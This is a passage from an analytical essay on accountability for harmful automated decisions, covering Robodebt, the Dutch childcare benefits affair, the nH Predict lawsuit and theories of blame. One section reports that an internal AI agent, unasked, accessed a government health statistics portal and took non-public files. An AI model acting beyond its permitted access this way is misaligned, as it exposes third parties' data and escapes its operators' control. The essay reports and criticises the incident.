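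Lumbroso proposes that every important recorded choice should include the condition that would have reversed it. A loan officer might write, "I would have approved this with debts below €4,000." The statement could be false, but a reviewer can test it against the officer's other decisions more easily than a reason like "poor credit risk". A record would pass the test if someone else could use it to predict what the decision-maker does when the facts change. Lumbroso developed the idea for AI agents that write software and supports it mainly with examples from his own work, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a bank.

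Software allows a more direct test, because an examiner can run it again with one fact changed. If Jonas suspects that his address counted against him, the examiner can enter the same application with an address in the richer district. If the result changes, the address mattered, even if the bank gave other reasons. The examiner can then repeat the test on ten thousand other applications to see how many people were affected by their address.

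A loan officer who received the altered application would remember Jonas, guess what the examiner was looking for, or be in a different mood. Researchers can send matched applications to many employers or banks and change only the name, and such experiments have found discrimination in hiring. But they measure how a group treats applicants on average, so they don't show why one person refused Jonas.

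The test works only if the bank has kept the version of the software that made the decision and the data it used. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, so an examiner would have to run each version of the application many times and compare how often the model refused each one. Changing one fact can also create an unrealistic applicant, or miss a bias that works through another fact, such as the name of a school. A rerun can show that Jonas's address changed the decision, but people still have to judge whether the bank was entitled to use the address.

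## Case reports of automated decisions that did harm

An examiner will rerun software only if someone with the power to demand it suspects an error. In the best-documented cases of harm from automated decisions, the people affected suspected an error long before anyone in authority would admit one. Inquiries and court judgments show what the decision-makers knew in the meantime and who eventually had to explain the error.

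### How Robodebt calculated a debt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The law based these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had records of the income people reported each fortnight, while the tax office had records of what employers had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in that period and used the result to calculate a debt.

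Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. In January she stops work to study and claims a student benefit of A$500 a fortnight, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Under a simplified means test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$400 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
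|---|---|---|
| Mia's real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her real income | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None | A$200 |

Mia earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, but the software spreads this over all 26, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. That is A$600 above the limit, so the software calculates that her benefit should have been A$300 a fortnight lower. Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$3,900, and a 10% penalty raises the demand to A$4,290, although she owes nothing.

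Another student might have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed the benefit from January and reported no income. That student would really owe A$3,900 but would have the same annual tax record as Mia. An official could tell the two apart by checking a few payslips.

Mia's situation resembles that of Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme. Amato told a later inquiry that she had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a benefit while studying, according to an article on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog. The article also describes government data on people who earned money while receiving benefits. The share of them with a stable income over the year ranged from under 3% to 10%, depending on the benefit. Averaging therefore relied on an assumption of stable income that was false for at least nine in ten of these people.

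### What the department knew

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how this rule came into use. Before Robodebt, a mismatch in the records was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, requiring employers to provide more detailed pay records. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Robodebt made recipients responsible for disproving the debt and was meant to keep officers out of most cases.

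From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. It left out a telephone number for the compliance staff so that people would respond online. Some people had moved and never received the letter. Others no longer had their payslips, because the scheme went back about five years and the department's website had advised keeping payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 76% of the people whose cases had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

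The officers had been useful mainly because they obtained the missing evidence, much as the best bail judges used facts the algorithm lacked. Software could also have requested fortnightly figures from employers. So the case is stronger evidence that the department needed those figures than that it needed a person to weigh them.

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A document sent to ministers in February 2015 said that legislation would be needed. By March, the cabinet proposal said that no legislation would be needed and no longer mentioned averaging. The inquiry could rely on written advice from before the scheme began, so its criticism does not depend on hindsight.

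By January 2017, newspapers had published many reports of wrong debts. A tribunal also set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept using the same rule for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn about them.

When Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Human review had worked for the few people who obtained it, but reviewing one debt did not change the averaging rule. Marta's right to have a loan officer reconsider her application has the same limit, because a successful review would not change how the software treats the next applicant.

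The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had the power to examine the whole scheme. In 2017 he asked whether it was legal, and officials defended it with new legal advice and a false explanation of the older warning. His report did not question whether the law allowed averaging, and ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser concluded that averaged income could not prove a debt.

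### Who answered for Robodebt

The courts dealt first with the government as a whole. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million and declared that debts based solely on averaged tax data were invalid. The declaration did not rule out averaging where other evidence showed that a person probably had a steady income. He thought the responsible ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

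The Royal Commission later found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Its new evidence led to a second settlement, which Justice Beach (2026) approved in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. By then the government had promised to refund or cancel the debts. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected with the debts, and the new settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

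The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, says about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected dates for fixed payments. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost twelve years after the mass letters began. The second settlement also covers a claim that officials knowingly or recklessly acted outside their powers, but no court tried that claim.

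Individuals faced fewer consequences. According to ACOSS, which represents community services, an inquiry into 16 current and former public servants found that 12 of them had committed 97 breaches of their code of conduct. Two former agency heads accounted for 25 of the breaches, but the commissioner could not punish them because they had left the public service. SBS reports that four people still in the public service received penalties such as fines and demotions.

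The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* covers six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation. Two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. Investigators did not refer either to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made. Morbidity and mortality conferences involve a similar trade-off between learning what happened and punishing people for it.

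The other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Scott Morrison, who supported the proposal as social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister, welcomed the result. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the result clears him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled the cabinet. Corrupt conduct is a narrower question than whether someone took enough care to check that a scheme was lawful.

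### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt's software identified possible debts and calculated the amounts. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often thousands of euros each. Software helped to select parents for investigation, but people decided how harshly to treat them.

The authority scored applications by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies, using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores but were not told why the scores were high.

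A high score was a reason to look at an application more closely. It could not show whether the parents had used the childcare and paid their share, so the official had to find that out. An official who does not know what raised the score cannot check that first, and may treat the score itself as evidence.

The worst financial harm came from a separate repayment rule that could be applied without software. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost could lose the whole benefit. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, of which a mother was supposed to pay €1,000 and the state €9,000. If she could prove payment of only €900, she had to repay the full €9,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reduced the benefit by a tenth, and she would have repaid €900.

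Officials also considered nationality without using the model. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found staff had been told to consider people's nationality and appearance when judging the risk of fraud. In other cases, a fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they had used the same childminding agency.

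For years, appealing to a court gave parents little protection, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, repeatedly upheld the strict rule. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the head of the data protection authority considered these rulings extraordinarily serious. The court abandoned the strict rule in October 2019, even though parliament had not changed the law. Officials and judges therefore had more choice than they claimed when they said the law required full repayment.

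Parents, a lawyer who represented many of them, journalists and a few members of parliament made the affair public. After a parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Resignation is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the tax authority had processed dual-nationality data it did not need, both to assess applications and in its risk system. A fine on a ministry is a weak deterrent. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that this one went back into the general government budget, which also pays for the tax authority.

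The fine greatly understates how much the families suffered. A press report copied in the AI Incident Database says that debts pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty and that authorities took more than a thousand children into foster care. The foster care figure alone does not show how many of those children would have stayed at home without the debts. A later parliamentary inquiry, published in 2024 and summarised by BTW Media, blamed parliament, the government and the courts. It traced the harm to decades of harsh fraud policy, which makes it hard to treat the risk model as the main cause.

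### nH Predict and the clinician's signature

The Dutch officials clearly had the power to decide. In a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, the parties disagree about whether clinicians made the decisions or only approved a computer's predictions.

nH Predict is a system that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued both companies. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private companies provide publicly funded health insurance, mainly to older Americans. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the central allegation is that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements.

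Gene Lokken, the first patient named in the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his nursing care while he still needed it, and his family paid for it until he died. The complaint also alleges that managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays close to the prediction. If so, the rule in practice was to stop paying at about the predicted date, without evidence of how well the patient had recovered by then. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, saying that the tool helps staff plan care and that clinicians decide according to Medicare's criteria.

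The most widely repeated allegation is that patients win more than 90% of their appeals. That figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed, and the complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If 100,000 patients lost their coverage, about 200 would appeal and more than 180 would win. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The figures are still a good reason to investigate, because they suggest that the insurer made many bad decisions and seldom had to reverse them.

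No court has yet found any of these allegations about the use of nH Predict to be true. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* records that in February 2025 a judge allowed some of the claims to continue. These claims concern UnitedHealth's promise in plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The court can therefore rule on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without settling whether people or software should make such decisions.

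UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence-gathering to cover only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused in September 2025 because splitting the process would cause delay and duplication. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the court later allowed the patients to seek evidence about the tool because the case depended on the insurer's contractual promises.

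The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the parties more time to prepare for the court's decision on whether the case can cover everyone in a similar position. In August, almost three years after the lawsuit began, the parties were still arguing about what the case would cover. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed that month, concerns whether UnitedHealth may add a new defence and whether customers can claim that they overpaid for their insurance.

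A clinician's signature does not show whether the clinician made the decision. The *SCHUFA* judgment treated a credit score as a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily, and the patients could make a similar argument if clinicians almost never departed from the prediction. But careful clinicians will often choose the same date as a good prediction, so agreement alone does not show that they deferred to it. The most revealing cases would be patients who got worse after the system made its prediction. If clinicians extended coverage for those patients, they were using their own judgment. If they stopped paying on the predicted date anyway, automation bias or pressure from managers would be more likely explanations.

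### A visit to a government portal that nobody ordered

In all these cases, an organisation chose to use a rule or a prediction. In June 2026, however, an AI agent at OpenAI that was researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Nobody at the company had asked it to do this. It retrieved non-public files as well as public ones. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

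There was no written rule to examine, and no reviewer had approved the step. Evidence was missing on whether the agent had permission to take the files, but a person could have asked the portal's owner. People had chosen to run the agent without the usual safeguards, and had decided what it could access and how closely to watch it. They also had to decide when to tell the Australian government. The case looks like a responsibility gap only if responsibility requires someone to have chosen the act itself.

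That last decision received most of the attention. OpenAI's staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and tests. On 10 September, the company notified the Australian agency responsible for Medicare by emailing an address for tips from the public. The agency's security team noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after it was sent.

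OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI had considered it cautious to wait for evidence, but other people bore the risk of the delay.

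Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the access without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The committee could question and criticise the company, but it depended on the company to report its own failure. A company can therefore be accountable for an act that no person chose, but only if someone finds out about it. The government is considering a duty to report such incidents, a measure OpenAI supports, and is examining whether the access broke Australian law.

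### Does the nearest person take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, its human operator can be blamed despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

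One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open. A light in the control room had gone out, which they took to mean that the valve was closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

Robodebt does not fit this pattern well. The scheme had removed most of the compliance officers who could have taken the blame, and the later inquiries focused on senior officials and ministers. At first, the department in effect blamed the recipients by adding a 10% penalty to their debts. It assumed they had failed to report their income, though many had reported it correctly. Like Elish's operators, the recipients had little control over the system, but they were its targets and did not operate it. Punishment later depended partly on whether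 someone still worked for the government, which is different from how closely they had worked with the system.

Dutch parents also took the blame before any official did. In the Medicare portal case, the agent had no human operator making each choice, and a senior executive apologised for the company. The theory is most relevant to nH Predict. If a clinician has to sign a refusal but faces pressure to follow the prediction, the signature makes the clinician easy to blame. This is a risk of the arrangement, but the case has not shown it, since the patients have so far sued the companies and not the clinicians.

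Elish's idea therefore explains few of these outcomes, but it is a useful warning that a rule requiring human approval may provide someone to blame without improving the decisions.

### Or can nobody change the decision?

Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, offered a different explanation in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). He described "accountability sinks", arrangements in which a process makes the decision and the people affected cannot reach anyone able to change it. An airline passenger who loses a seat may complain to the person at the desk, who did not make the policy and cannot change it. The complaint never reaches the managers who could. Davies argued that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

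Robodebt was very close to this description for the people who received the letters. They could not find a telephone number for the compliance staff, the debt notices did not explain the calculation, and officers had instructions to send people back to the website. But the tribunal could cancel a debt, and ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time, as they eventually did with a single announcement.

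The people who could change the rule kept that power, but the process made it easier for them not to use it, because complaints stayed with people who could correct only one debt at a time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that some officials deliberately misled others, which a badly designed process cannot explain.

The Dutch affair is a clearer example. The officials said they were applying the law, the courts upheld their actions, and parliament had passed the law and demanded a tough approach to fraud. This resembles von Foerster's description of politicians who like to say they had no choice. Yet the Council of State changed the rule once it decided to, so the apparent lack of choice was partly a belief about the law that nobody in power had tested.

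If the complaint about nH Predict is right, patients could get a refusal reversed, but only 0.2% tried, so the option did little for the rest. The Medicare portal case fits Davies's account least well. By the time anyone noticed the agent's access, nobody could reverse it, but OpenAI could still change its safeguards and answer for them.

Davies's account fits the two welfare cases better than Elish's does, although neither explains all of the harm. It also suggests that when a reviewer finds the same mistake in ten files, someone should have a duty to consider whether the rule itself is wrong, which gives a practical test of a review procedure. Similarly, the Royal Commission recommended a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, and it wanted the new tribunal to publish them. It also recommended that governments open the rules behind automated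 decisions to independent experts and consider setting up a body to audit them.

### Which failures become known

Robodebt and the Dutch repayment rule are poor examples of automated systems mishandling difficult uncertainties. Robodebt needed little more than division and subtraction, and a clerk with a calculator would have reached the same wrong answer for Mia. People chose the rule, were warned about it and kept it. Government lawyers had foreseen the problem, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

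Automation still made the harm much larger. The department sent 20,000 letters a week, contacting about as many people each week as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. If officers had still reviewed the cases, some would probably have noticed that the payslips did not match the debts.

These cases include only failures that somebody discovered, and some kinds of failure are easier to discover than others. A payslip can prove that Robodebt calculated a debt wrongly, whereas a wrongly refused loan leaves no such proof. Courts can also examine simple written rules more easily than a model with thousands of interacting numbers. This may be partly why simple software is common among the known failures.

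The cases cannot show how often automated decisions do harm, since no inquiry investigates a system that worked. They also cannot show that automated decisions are worse than human ones, which would require a matched sample of decisions that people made without software, including those nobody complained about. No such comparison exists even for Robodebt. Before 2015, officers sometimes used averaging too, often with the recipient's agreement. A fair test would have to check a random sample of the debts they raised against the payslips.
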